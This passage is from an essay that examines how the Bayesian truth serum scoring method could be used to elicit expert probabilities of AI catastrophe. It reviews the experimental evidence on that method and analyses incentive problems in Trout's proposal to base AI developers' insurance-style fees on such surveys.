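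Logarithmic ranges are less useful for calculating an average. If all 34 experts in the "3% to 30%" range moved from 5% to 20%, the panel's mean would rise by 5.1 percentage points. If all 15 in the "0.03% to 0.3%" range moved from 0.03% to 0.3%, the mean would rise by only 0.04 points. A surveyor who needs a mean should therefore split the upper ranges, perhaps at 7% to separate people who say 5% from those who say 10%, and merge the two lowest ranges.

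The scoring formula treats the ranges as labels with no order, so the surveyor could shuffle them without changing any scores. If 1% and 2% are in different ranges, an expert who believes 1% gets no credit for reporting 2% rather than 90%. If they are in the same range, reporting 2% doesn't change the expert's score. A large lie lowers an expert's expected score more than a small one only when experts with similar estimates also have similar expectations of their colleagues, as in the earlier example with low, medium and high estimates.

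Scores can therefore jump up and down along the scale. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, experts chose one of seven ranges for the change in Australian oil prices. Lehmann reports that predicted rises of 11% to 25% and of 51% or more earned high positive scores, while a predicted rise of 26% to 50% earned a negative one. He concludes that the survey must have violated the truth serum's assumptions.

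That is possible, but the same pattern can also occur when the assumptions hold. Suppose expert opinion is equally likely to be polarised (42% low, 20% medium and 38% high estimates) or concentrated (20%, 60% and 20%). If it is polarised, honest experts score +0.25 for "low", −0.59 for "medium" and +0.23 for "high". Low and high answers are both surprisingly common because the experts who gave medium estimates expected more others to agree with them.

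Treating probability ranges as labels can give experts a stronger incentive to report tiny probabilities honestly. Under the logarithmic proper scoring rule at $50 a point, an expert who believes 0.01% and reports 0.1% expects to lose about 3 cents. Under the truth serum, the same misreport could cost several dollars, because payments depend on how many colleagues choose each range and not on the probabilities inside the ranges.

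### A draft question

In this draft, the computing threshold and the make-up of the panel are invented.

> Assume that a developer trains an AI system with more than 10²⁸ arithmetic operations before the end of 2030. What is the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe between 1 January 2031 and 31 December 2050? A catastrophe means that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period within those dates die during that period because of AI. Include human extinction. Count a death if it would not have happened without something an AI system did, recommended or helped a person to do, whether or not anybody intended the death. Choose the range that contains your estimate, or the higher range if your estimate is exactly on a boundary.

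| Answer | Percentage | Chances in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.003% | Fewer than 3 |
| B | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 to 30 |
| C | 0.03% to 0.3% | 30 to 300 |
| D | 0.3% to 3% | 300 to 3,000 |
| E | 3% to 30% | 3,000 to 30,000 |
| F | 30% or more | 30,000 or more |

> 150 people are answering this question: 60 from universities, 50 from AI companies and 40 from governments and non-profit organisations. They have all read the same instructions. What percentage of them do you think will choose each answer, from A to F? Your six figures must add up to 100%. You may use decimals.

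The second column of figures uses a single denominator, so nobody has to compare "1 in 300" with "1 in 3,000". People may still answer differently than they would on a form that showed only odds or only percentages, so the pilot has to test for this.

The published medians for 2050 all fall in D or E, so most experts will probably choose one of those two, and A and F may get almost no responses.

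### How many people each range needs

The information score depends on the logarithm of the share of people who choose an answer, and in a small sample that share is partly luck. If p is the share who would choose the answer in an unlimited population and n is the number of respondents, the standard error of the logarithm, a measure of how far luck typically moves it, is approximately

√[(1 − p) / (n × p)]

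| True share | 100 respondents | 339 respondents | 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The middle column uses 100 respondents, the size of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. With a true share of 3%, the standard error is 0.57 points, while answering honestly gains a respondent only about 0.30 points in the strong-or-weak example. At most one person will choose the answer about one time in five, and five or more will choose it about as often. The answer's score is 1.61 points higher if five people choose it than if one does, a difference of about $80 at $50 a point.

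This luck does not by itself give anyone a reason to lie, since a respondent who cares only about the expected score can ignore it. But it makes the payment more like a lottery ticket, which may put off cautious people. It also makes the scores hard to interpret, because an answer that looks surprisingly common may have had two extra supporters by chance. The surveyor would need about 360 respondents to bring the standard error for a 3% share down to 0.30, and about 3,200 to bring it down to 0.10.

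Ranges that few respondents choose also distort the incentive, because each respondent's own answer counts toward the share for the range they choose. With 100 respondents, choosing a range that attracts 3% of the others raises the expected information score by 0.18 compared with an unlimited sample. For a range that attracts 40%, the increase is 0.01. The difference between these increases is more than half the gain from honesty, and it favours rare answers, which in this survey are the most extreme. The version for limited samples adds imaginary answers, which cause about the same bias.

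Surveyors should therefore use the pilot to choose boundaries that leave at least 10% of respondents in each range. With 100 people, that probably means four or five ranges. They should settle the boundaries before the main survey. If respondents know that the surveyor may later merge two ranges, they lose nothing by choosing the wrong one.

### Panels of a few people

When only a handful of people are qualified to answer a question, the original scoring can give a higher score to a false answer than to an honest one, as in the earlier example with three people. Witkowski and Parkes designed a robust version that makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more, but only for questions with two possible answers, such as "Is the probability 1% or higher?"

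It scores each respondent with the help of two others:

1. Take the second person's prediction of the share who will answer yes.
2. Move it up if the first person answered yes, or down if they answered no. The size of the move is the prediction itself or 100% minus the prediction, whichever is smaller.
3. Compare the result, y, with the third person's answer. The first person scores 2y − y² if the third person said yes and 1 − y² if they said no.
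4. Score the first person's own prediction in the same way and add the two scores.

In the three-person example, suppose the first and third people say yes and the second says no. The first person predicted 76.4% and the second 33.9%. The rule moves 33.9% up to 67.8%, which earns the first person 0.90. The first person's own prediction earns another 0.94, for a total of 1.84 out of a possible 2. Before knowing what the others said, this person expects 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.66 for a false one.

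The first person gets a higher score, on average, by answering honestly. If their evidence points to yes, they should think that the second person's prediction is too low. The quadratic scoring rule in step 3 gives a higher average score the closer y is to what the first person would believe if they knew both people's evidence. An honest answer moves y toward that belief, and a false one moves it away.

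The robust version never produces a negative payment, and it can handle predictions of 0% or 100%. It can score people in groups of three as they reply, so the surveyor does not have to keep every answer secret until the end. It still requires a common prior, and it has no fixed budget. It also rewards conformity. If everyone says yes and predicts 100%, each person scores the full 2, while the honest person in the example expects 1.61.

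A surveyor could recover some detail by asking about several thresholds, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%. But the proof assumes that respondents have only two kinds of evidence, and someone who believes 1.1% may expect fewer colleagues to say yes to "1% or higher" than someone who believes 20%. The people closest to a threshold have the weakest reason to answer honestly. Witkowski and Parkes also designed a version that works without a common prior, but each person must make predictions both before and after seeing their evidence, which suits product reviews better than surveys of experts who formed their opinions years ago.

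*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) offers an extension for questions with more than two answers. It compares each respondent with one colleague. If their answers differ, the respondent's information score is zero. If they match, the score is 1 divided by the share of people the colleague predicted would give that answer. For example, matching on an answer the colleague expected 25% of people to give earns 4 points. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

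An honest respondent always expects an information score of 1. Lying has a lower expected score if the people who hold each opinion predict a larger share for it than anyone else does. This condition is an extra assumption, and it fails in the earlier example with low, medium and high estimates, where everyone predicts that 30% will answer "medium". An expert with a high estimate would expect 1 point for "high", 1 point for "medium" and 0.69 for "low", so the extension gives this expert no reason to avoid saying "medium", while the original truth serum gives a small one.

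The extension also works poorly for rare answers. If colleagues who give an answer predict a 4% share for it, an honest respondent who also gives it has a 4% chance of scoring 25 and a 96% chance of scoring nothing. Averaging over every colleague reduces this variation, but a panel small enough to need the extension has few colleagues. Respondents could also collude by all giving the same answer and predicting a 1% share for it. Each would earn 100 points for information, far more than they could lose for bad predictions under a quadratic rule.

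### What payment can improve

Payment can help people judge low probabilities. According to Lehmann, *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (Atanasov, Consigny and colleagues, 2025) compared plain questioning with different scoring rules in an experiment on unlikely events. One was the Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Another, proxy scoring, pays people for being close to the group's combined estimate. Proxy scoring made judgments significantly more accurate than plain questioning did, and about as accurate as the Brier score did.

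That is encouraging for surveys about AI because proxy scoring, like the truth serum, doesn't require a known outcome. But proxy scoring is a simpler rule, and the result doesn't show that experts would respond to the truth serum in the same way.

The similar performance of the two rules is also surprising because errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and somebody reports 2%. At $100 a point, this error lowers their expected payment by about 4 cents under the Brier score and $1.62 under the logarithmic rule. People are unlikely to have worked harder for 4 cents, so they may have taken more care because they knew somebody would score their answers.

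No payment rule can correct a misleading scale. If the form leads every expert whose estimate is 0.1% to answer 5%, and they expect it to mislead their colleagues in the same way, their scores stay the same. The same is true when all experts habitually understate their estimates. Higher payments would make experts study the form more carefully, but that wouldn't help because the form itself is misleading. The surveyor can detect the problem only by giving other experts a different form. If the medians from the two forms are several answer ranges apart, the surveyor should publish both rather than choose the more convenient one.

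## Instructions, payment and what experiments have found

Payment can change people's answers only if they believe it depends on honesty. The surveyor can explain the scoring in full, show respondents their scores as they go, or assure them that honest answers earn the most. Nearly every experiment on the truth serum has used the assurance, sometimes with scores, so the results are better evidence about the assurance than about Prelec's formula.

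### What to tell respondents

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, worded their instructions in a way that most later studies have followed. They told respondents that an MIT professor had recently invented "Truth Scoring", that the journal *Science* had published it, and that honest people score higher overall. They did not explain the formula, because they thought the details might confuse people or encourage them to game the scores. In their view, respondents only need to believe that the method rewards honesty on average.

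Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". The surveyor would get the same effect without calculating any scores, since respondents have to take the claim on trust. Forecasters scored by a proper scoring rule rarely study the formula either, but the assurance that honesty pays is true for them whatever anybody else does. Under the truth serum, it is true only if the other respondents are honest and Prelec's assumptions hold. In the earlier example of pessimists and optimists, a pessimist with a reassuring test result could expect to earn $24 more by lying, so a surveyor who had promised them that honesty pays would have misled them.

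Lehmann also worries that people who discover this will stop trusting researchers' instructions. The risk is greater with AI experts than with online workers, because many experts can follow the mathematics, they can easily find Prelec's paper, and a standing panel relies on them coming back.

### Names that do not exist

To test the assurance, experimenters need questions on which they can detect a false answer. Weaver and Prelec showed people names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. Their first experiment used 72 items and 133 people at two universities. Some received the assurance and competed for $25 prizes, which went to the top-scoring third. The rest entered a lottery with a one-in-three chance of winning $25. The experimenters also offered some people in each group 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

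In the second experiment, 117 students answered 60 items online. The truth serum now paid $1.50 for each point of information score, and respondents saw the payment after every answer. The reward for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents.

| Incentive | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Payment for claiming recognition | 42% | 55% |
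| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

In the first experiment, people in the truth serum groups recognised 57% of the real items, compared with 58% in the group with neither incentive, so they were not just saying no to everything. They also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire, which suggests they took more care.

The scores mostly supported the assurance. In the first experiment's truth serum group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored −0.99 on average, and denying it scored +0.34. But in the group that was paid only for claiming recognition, a false claim scored +0.23 and a denial +0.08. False claims were surprisingly common in that group because many people made them and few expected others to. If the experimenters had paid that group by its scores, they would have rewarded false claims over honest denials.

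The incentive also did not correct sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of the truth serum group claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction" and 43% claimed to know a third *Sister Act* film, though neither exists. The figures were about the same without the incentive. These people were probably thinking of "interjection" and of the two real films.

In one small experiment, 27 people answered the same 60 questions without the assurance. They saw a payment after each answer but were given no explanation and were not asked to be honest. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items overall, but the share fell as they went on. By the last quarter of the survey, it was lower than in either the truth serum group or the unincentivised group of the second experiment, though only the difference from the unincentivised group was statistically significant.

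Lehmann counts this as evidence for the truth serum itself, but it is weak evidence, and not only because of the sample size. The experimenters reused the scores from the previous experiment instead of asking for predictions, so nobody's pay depended on what the other 26 people did. Respondents learned that they lost money by claiming to know unfamiliar names, which they could have learned from any fixed table of payments. Experts answering a single question about AI catastrophe would have no chance to learn in this way.

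Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth, while paying everyone 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. The 70 participants claimed to recognise 21% of the invented items under the truth serum and 52% under oath.

### Votes on a donation

People often say they would give more than they actually do. Weaver and Prelec asked an online panel to vote on whether everybody in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. The share in favour was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. In a third group, which also voted hypothetically but received the truth serum's assurance and payments, 47% were in favour. Practising with the scoring beforehand made little difference, with 50% in favour.

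That looks like a complete solution, but the four groups had only 114 people in total. With fewer than 30 in each, the margin of error on the difference between 44% and 47% is about 26 percentage points. A similar experiment by Barrage and Lee, which Lehmann describes, found a partial effect. Averaged over two causes, 40% voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one and 66% for a hypothetical one under the assurance. The assurance worked only on women and on people new to such experiments, so it may not work well on a panel of mostly male AI experts who answer surveys regularly.

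### Coins and dice

Frank and colleagues tested the assurance on thousands of online workers. In one experiment, each person flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43% tails. Another 1,822 people read that an algorithm from MIT would judge how truthful they were, and that the top third would win 50 cents. They reported 47% tails. Assuming nobody reported a head as a tail, the control group reported 14% of their tails as heads, compared with 6% in the second group.

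The scoring formula can't explain this improvement. Everybody knows that a fair coin lands heads half the time, so a person's own flip tells them nothing about other people's. If everyone is honest and expects others to be, heads and tails both score zero, and lying doesn't lower anyone's score. The assurance must have caused the improvement, perhaps because people disliked the thought of a machine catching them. Lehmann adds that nobody had a reason to flip the coin at all, whereas much of the work in a survey of experts is forming an opinion.

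Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others. They take this as support for the assumption that people treat their own answers as evidence about the group. But someone who lied to earn a cent may expect other people to lie too.

A second experiment replaced the coin with a die and paid a cent for each spot. It had three groups of about 1,000 people each. The control group had no incentive to be honest, the second group received the assurance, and the third received the assurance and saw the current score beside each possible answer. Both truth serum groups reported more believable rolls than the control group, and showing the scores made no significant difference.

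Showing live scores would be a mistake in a survey of experts, because a respondent who sees that "above 10%" currently scores +0.92 could choose it for the score, whatever they believe. Practice questions on another subject are a safer way to show how the scoring works.

### Experiments on opinions and sensitive subjects

The results are less favourable when researchers ask about opinions. *Incentives in Surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) reports a large experiment on health and happiness. With the ordinary questionnaire, the truth serum had no effect, and the data were already good without it. Another version had an answer already selected, which tempts people to leave it as it is. There, the truth serum made respondents work harder and reduced this bias on questions about well-being, but had no effect on those about health. If the same is true of AI experts, paying them would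 help most where the form encourages lazy answers, and a better form could provide some of that benefit without payment.

In a 2021 study of 402 people, Philipp Schoenegger found that the truth serum changed the pattern of answers to four of seven philosophical questions, such as whether torture is ever permissible. The study could not show that the new answers were more honest, since nobody knows what the participants thought. Unlike the control group, the truth serum group could also win a bonus and had to predict other people's answers.

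Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the experiment with 706 people in four groups. The first group received only a fixed fee. The second could also win a £1 bonus for the "quality" of its answers. The third made predictions alongside its answers but had no bonus. The fourth had the full truth serum, with the assurance, the predictions and the bonus. The first two groups made their predictions at the end, so that all four did the same amount of work.

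This time the truth serum group did not differ significantly from the fixed-fee group on any of the seven questions, although one question came very close. Its p-value was 0.007006, and the researchers had set a significance threshold of 0.007 to allow for seven tests. Without rounding, the threshold would have been 0.00714 (0.05 divided by seven), and that question would have passed. That would still have been weak evidence by their own criteria, and two other statistical tests showed no differences.

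The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. Ostojic (2022) published the reviews in *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum as an incentive-compatible design*. Zoltan Dienes, the statistical reviewer, pointed out that the observed effect was almost as large as the one the study had been designed to detect. The researchers followed his advice to "reserve judgment" rather than conclude that the truth serum does not work.

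They also found some signs that making predictions can change people's answers. A surveyor can avoid this by having every respondent give all their own answers before seeing the prediction questions.

The result of a second registered report is harder to explain away. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." The researchers expected people to hide unpleasant opinions, so they predicted that the truth serum would increase agreement, but it reduced it. On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 25.0 in the control group and about 23 in the two truth serum groups. A difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

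Neville and Williams also tested whether paying people early would make the promise more credible. They split the survey into two parts and paid one of the truth serum groups its first bonuses, of 50 pence each, between the parts. Early payment made no difference to the answers. It may have confused people, since 76% of that group could say afterwards what share of participants would win a bonus, compared with 96% of the group paid entirely at the end.

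One explanation for the main result is that respondents who knew somebody would examine their answers gave the ones they thought the researchers wanted. Experts in a survey about AI catastrophe could likewise guess what the sponsor hopes to hear. The other explanation is that the researchers misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For example, one statement was that younger people are usually more productive at their jobs than older people, and young respondents might agree without thinking but disagree after reflection. The data can't show which explanation is right.

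Before this study appeared, Lehmann concluded that the assurance "robustly improves the accuracy of reports". That now seems too strong. The assurance has worked best when people had a small financial reason to make a false claim about a simple fact. It has had mixed effects on opinions, which are closer to what a survey about AI catastrophe would collect.

### Surveys of experts

In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum to ask psychologists about ten questionable research practices. According to Lehmann, each respondent said whether they had engaged in the practice, what share of their peers had, and how many of those peers would admit it. Some respondents also received a link to Prelec's paper and were told that the scoring rewards truthful answers. They admitted to slightly more misconduct than the others. Respondents had a reason to deny misconduct, so the increase probably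 reflects greater honesty. It also shows that telling people the scoring rewards truth can influence even professionals who know how experiments work.

Lehmann objects that the third question undermined the scoring, which relies on people expecting one another to be honest. A survey about AI risk should therefore not ask experts how many of their colleagues will understate the risk.

In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used the truth serum to elicit experts' long-range forecasts of energy prices, the nearest precedent for a survey about AI catastrophe. They reported that the short-term forecasts had come true, but Lehmann notes that they gave no measure of error and no benchmark, so the study cannot show that the payments improved the forecasts. It does show a practical difficulty in having to explain the erratic scores described earlier to the experts who lost money, even if the theory allows such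 scores.

Researchers have also used the method to ask people about crimes they might commit. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026), in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, applied it to choices economists use to measure how bad an illness is, such as whether to accept a risk of death for a cure.

No survey of AI risk appears to have used the truth serum. Lehmann lists none among the method's applications.

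Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers collected both opinions and predictions, so it gives an idea of what the scores might look like. On its question about scaling up existing techniques, 17% of respondents agreed, while the average prediction was that 47% would. If we use that average in place of the geometric mean, agreeing would have scored about −1.0 and disagreeing about +0.4, a difference of more than $70 at $50 a point.

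### A draft explanation for AI experts

All the studies above that gave respondents an explanation relied on the assurance, so there is no good evidence on how people behave once they understand the truth serum. Lehmann reports that respondents made more effort under a simpler rival, peer betting, when the experimenters explained the payments completely. With AI experts the surveyor has little choice, because anything left out of the instructions is a short search away. This draft states the conditions instead of promising that honesty pays:

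> You will receive $100, plus or minus an amount that depends on your answers and everybody else's. You gain money if more people choose your answer than the group predicted, and lose money if fewer do. You also lose money if your predictions are inaccurate. In theory, an honest answer has the highest expected payment if the other respondents are honest and would draw the same conclusions as you from the same evidence. We cannot guarantee that this panel meets those conditions, and an honest answer may earn less than another would have. The appendix gives the formula and a worked example.

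This text is less persuasive than the usual wording and may affect people's answers less. In the pilot, the surveyor can give half the respondents this text and the other half an equally accurate version that begins with an example, then check whether both groups understand the payments and give similar answers.

### Prizes distort the incentive

Most experiments gave a fixed prize to the top third of scorers, or in Neville and Williams's case the top half, instead of paying people in proportion to their scores. This is cheap and easy to explain, and nobody can lose money. But Lehmann warns that it badly distorts the incentives, because respondents want to maximise their chance of winning the prize rather than their expected score.

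In this invented example, as before, 60% of experts have a high estimate if the evidence for the risk is strong, and 20% do if it is weak. But everybody now starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance that the evidence is strong. An expert with a high estimate raises that to 25%. The table shows this expert's prospects in a very large panel of honest respondents, with α = 1.

| What the expert does | Expected total score | Chance of a prize |
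|---|---|---|
| Answers "high" and predicts that 30% will do so | +0.02 | 14% |
| Answers "low" and predicts that 22% will answer "high" | −0.20 | 31% |

In the first row, the expert answers honestly. In the second, the expert copies both the answer and the prediction of somebody with a low estimate. The expert earns about $11 more by being honest if each point pays $50, but about $26 more by copying if the top third of scorers each win $150.

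When the evidence turns out to be strong, "high" wins by a large margin, with an information score of +0.82. Under proportional pay, that margin makes up for the low probability of winning. A prize is worth the same whatever the margin, so the expert does better to give the answer that is more likely to win. Prizes would therefore discourage experts who have unusual evidence of danger from reporting it.

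The problem is smaller when a survey has dozens of questions, because each one has less effect on a respondent's total score. Lehmann also considers it mostly theoretical when respondents don't understand the scoring. Neither point would apply to a survey that asked AI experts one question and gave them the formula.

### Losses and caution

One problem with proportional pay is that people can lose money. The theorem assumes that respondents care only about their expected score, but most people dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. *Lossed in translation* describes an experiment with 183 students in Amsterdam, which confirmed that this aversion to losses distorts people's reports even under a proper scoring rule. An adjusted version of the rule brought their reports closer to their true beliefs.

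The truth serum can push experts who dislike losses toward moderate answers. In the earlier example with low, medium and high estimates, an expert with a high estimate who answers honestly has a 71% chance of scoring +0.31 and a 29% chance of scoring −0.49, for an average of +0.08. Answering "medium" always scores zero. But if the expert feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain, the honest answer is worth −0.06 on average, and "medium" becomes the better choice. This adds to any pressure experts may already feel to sound moderate.

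A surveyor might promise that nobody's total payment will fall below zero, as Weaver and Prelec did in the study that gave no explanation. The promise does no harm unless a respondent's total reaches zero, after which they can guess wildly without losing more money. To prevent this, the basic fee has to cover the worst possible score. With three answers and the floor on predictions described earlier (ε = 0.03), the worst score is −9.2, so the fee would have to be about $460 at $50 a point.

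For the same average cost, the surveyor could offer every respondent a chance at a prize of about $690, with the chance set by their score. The worst possible score would give no chance of winning, a score of zero would give 67%, and the best possible score would make winning certain. Each point would add about 7 percentage points. Because respondents can only win or not win, they would want to maximize their expected score, however much they dislike risk. Unlike a prize for the top third, this one rewards each extra point equally, even for respondents already well ahead of the others. Economists have used the same method with proper scoring rules.

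### Anonymity and payment to charity

People speak more freely about sensitive matters when they are anonymous, but the surveyor has to know whom to pay. Weaver and Prelec concede that anonymity may work better than payment when the subject is embarrassing enough. The surveyor can partly preserve anonymity while still paying people by replacing names with code numbers and having a separate organisation send the money.

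The payment amounts can still reveal an expert's answer. Everyone who chooses the same answer receives the same information score, and prediction scores are often small. In the first worked example, with a fee of $100 and $50 a point, the three answers would have earned about $89, $103 and $146 before the prediction score. Anyone who knew the published results and saw a payment of $145 could guess that the expert had answered "above 10%". An employee of an AI company would have reason to worry about that. A lottery with a single prize hides the answer much better, because the payment shows only whether the expert won.

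John and colleagues kept the psychologists they surveyed anonymous by giving the money to charity on their behalf. This can also help with government employees and others who may not accept payment. But if a surveyor uses the original formula with α = 1 and sends all the money to one charity, the charity will receive the same amount whether or not people answer honestly, because the total is fixed. It is better to let each respondent choose a charity. If half of them choose the same one, about half of any extra money that one of them earns for it will come out of what the others who chose it would have earned for it.

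### Whether the sums are large enough

None of the experiments offered more than about $25, and most participants were students or online workers. In the strong-or-weak example, at $50 a point, an honest answer was worth about $15 more than a lie. An AI researcher earning $500,000 a year (an invented but plausible salary) makes $15 in less than four minutes.

Paying more per point would make experts' pay riskier. If each point paid $740, the amount needed to make $100 worth of research worthwhile, the payments for the highest and lowest information scores in the first worked example would differ by more than $840. Experts who had done nothing wrong could lose several hundred dollars, and might not answer the next survey.

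Small payments can still make a difference. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) found that people gave significantly different forecasts, with less upward bias, when their pay depended on accuracy. All the major surveys of inflation expectations pay a flat fee, as surveys about AI usually do. But inflation figures come out every month, so respondents knew their forecasts could be checked. Payment can also backfire with experts who take part because they care about the subject. Lehmann cites research suggesting that payment can weaken people's intrinsic motivation to be accurate.

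The score may matter more to such people than the money. Weaver and Prelec suggest that scoring turns a survey into something like a test, so the surveyor can reasonably ask people to prepare. They also suggest that competition gives respondents a reputation to protect. AI researchers are used to being ranked, but a public ranking would reveal their answers just as the payments do, so the surveyor should send each expert only their own result.

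The surveyor can test the effect of truth serum payments by randomly assigning some experts to receive them and the rest to receive a flat fee. Both groups would give their own answers and then predict the other experts' answers. If the groups spend the same time and give similar estimates, the payments are probably not worth their cost. But a small difference would be hard to detect. Schoenegger and Verheyen calculated that they needed 333 people to compare two groups reliably, and the Forecasting Research Institute's whole panel has 339.

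## When respondents gain from a low estimate: fees for AI developers

A payment of $50 a point means little to a respondent whose employer must pay a fee based on the survey's result. Trout's 2024 proposal creates this conflict of interest, because AI developers would help estimate the risk that determines their own fees.

### How the scheme would work

Trout began with disasters that cost more than the company responsible could ever pay. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. No court can make it pay the full damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Private insurers can't cover losses of that size either. He therefore proposed charging developers in advance:

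1. The law requires every developer that trains an AI system above a threshold of computing power to hold government cover against AI disasters.
2. The developer pays a fee for each training run, and riskier runs cost more.
3. A government agency regularly surveys independent experts and the developers themselves about the probability of a disaster, and pays them according to the truth serum.
4. The agency estimates how much harm the disaster would do. The fee depends on the probability and the harm.
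5. The fees help to pay for safety research. Developers contribute to the projects they value, and the government adds public money.

The matching rule in the last step is Quadratic Financing, which favours projects with many supporters. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if a single developer gave $4 million.

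Nobody could claim on an insurance policy against human extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the fee for such a risk as effectively a tax, which makes developers bear a cost they would otherwise impose on everybody else. The US government already backs insurers of terrorism risk and has done the same for nuclear power, but it charges essentially flat rates, which give nobody a reason to take more care.

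### Why Trout chose a survey

The agency could estimate the risk itself, send inspectors to the developers, or leave courts to add punitive damages after a smaller accident. Trout argued that a survey would make better use of what people privately know and would show developers more clearly which risks they must reduce to lower their fees. Courts can also act only after an accident, and the first serious accident might be the catastrophe.

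Trout later gave an example of a poor government estimate. A 1975 report for the US government put the frequency of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core at once in 20,000 years of operation. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming about once in 400 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been less pessimistic than their premiums suggest. They also had their own money at stake and sent engineers to inspect the reactors. The example counts against leaving the estimate to a government, but it supports inspections at least as well as it supports surveys.

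The claim about clearer signals depends on which questions are in the survey. A developer cannot learn from a single probability of catastrophe whether to work on security, biological weapons or loss of control, so the agency would need a separate question about each. Respondents would also have to know what safety measures the developer had taken. The developer could then lower its fee by becoming safer, but it could also do so by persuading a few hundred respondents that it had become safer when it had not.

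### What a false answer is worth

Suppose the agency surveys 200 people and sets the fee at their mean probability multiplied by a loss of $1 trillion. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the respondents give exact percentages. A developer who believes the risk is 10% reports 1%. This lowers the mean by 9 percentage points divided by 200, or 0.045 points, and the developer's fee by $450 million.

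Trout's first answer to this problem is to pay respondents more. In the strong-or-weak example, an honest answer gained an expert 0.30 points on average. To make honesty worth $450 million, the agency would have to pay

$450 million / 0.30 = $1.5 billion per point

At that rate, an honest developer with a high estimate in the same example would win about $510 million if the evidence for the risk turned out to be strong and lose about $885 million if it turned out weak. If 10% of people favour an answer, luck alone would typically move its score by about 0.21 points, or $320 million, in a panel of 200. The agency could not pay university researchers on the same scale, because they could not cover a loss of $885 million. If it paid only the developers at the higher rate, the scores would no longer guarantee a fixed budget.

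A larger panel would make a single false answer less profitable, but a developer could have several employees on it. With 2,000 respondents, the same false answer would save $45 million, so $150 million per point would be enough to deter it. But a developer with ten employees on that panel could still save $450 million if all ten gave the false answer. If the estimate applied to three training runs, the savings would triple.

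A loss of $1 trillion is also modest for a catastrophe. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at roughly $16 trillion. With that figure in the formula, the false answer would save $7.2 billion, and the agency would have to pay $24 billion per point.

The payments needed are smaller if the respondent is an employee who answers privately and is paid personally. An employee who owns 0.01% of the company would gain about $45,000 from the $450 million saving. Matching that would take $150,000 per point, which is expensive but conceivable. The payment would work only if the employer could not find out how the employee answered, and could not reward or punish them for it.

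### Using the median instead

If the fee depended on the median, an extremely low answer would reduce it no more than a moderately low one. A developer whose honest estimate was already below the median could not reduce the fee by understating that estimate.

A developer with a higher estimate could still gain. The median of 200 answers is halfway between the 100th and 101st, counting from the lowest. Suppose the 99th, 100th and 101st answers are 4.9%, 5.0% and 5.1%, so the median is 5.05%. If the developer reports 1% instead of 10%, every answer in between moves up one place, and the median becomes 4.95%. The fee falls by $1 billion, more than twice as much as it would if the agency used the mean.

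Since people favour round numbers, the three middle answers might well all be 5%, and then the false answer would save nothing. Occasionally it would save far more. Suppose half the panel said 3% or less and the other half said 5% or more, with 3% and 5% as the two middle answers. The false answer would then lower the median from 4% to 3% and the fee by $10 billion. The developer does not know in advance which will happen, so the expected saving may be as large as with the mean.

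Using the median also lets respondents gain as much from a small lie as from a large one. Lowering an answer from just above the middle to just below it affects the fee as much as reporting zero, and the truth serum penalises small lies least.

### Leaving developers out of their own fees

Trout's next safeguard is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The developer then saves nothing directly by understating the risk, so the agency would not need to pay $1.5 billion per point to prevent understatement.

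The developer's answers still affect its competitors. If one developer reports 20% instead of 10%, and the agency excludes one answer when it calculates each rival's fee, each rival pays about $500 million more. The developer does not receive that money, but it gains if its rivals have less to spend on their next systems. Trout describes the industry as in an "existential race for market share". A developer might not overstate its estimate if a high one would bring stricter rules for everybody, including itself.

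Two developers could also help each other by each understating the risk when the agency calculates the other's fee. Both would save as much as if they had understated their own. They would not need a written agreement, because the survey is repeated regularly and either could retaliate in the next round. Some technology companies own shares in AI developers they compete with, so the agency would have to exclude their answers as well.

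The safeguard also discards information the survey is meant to collect. The people who know most about a developer's next system work for that developer. Their answers might be useful for understanding AI risk in general but could not raise the fee for the system they know best.

### Who counts as independent

Trout also wants independent experts to outnumber developers, but a bare majority would not protect the estimate. Suppose that 101 independent experts and 99 people from AI companies all believe the risk is 10%, but those from the companies report 1%. The mean is 5.5%, so the fee falls from $100 billion to about $55 billion. If the fee is based on the median instead, and every company answer is below every independent one, the fee depends on the two lowest independent estimates.

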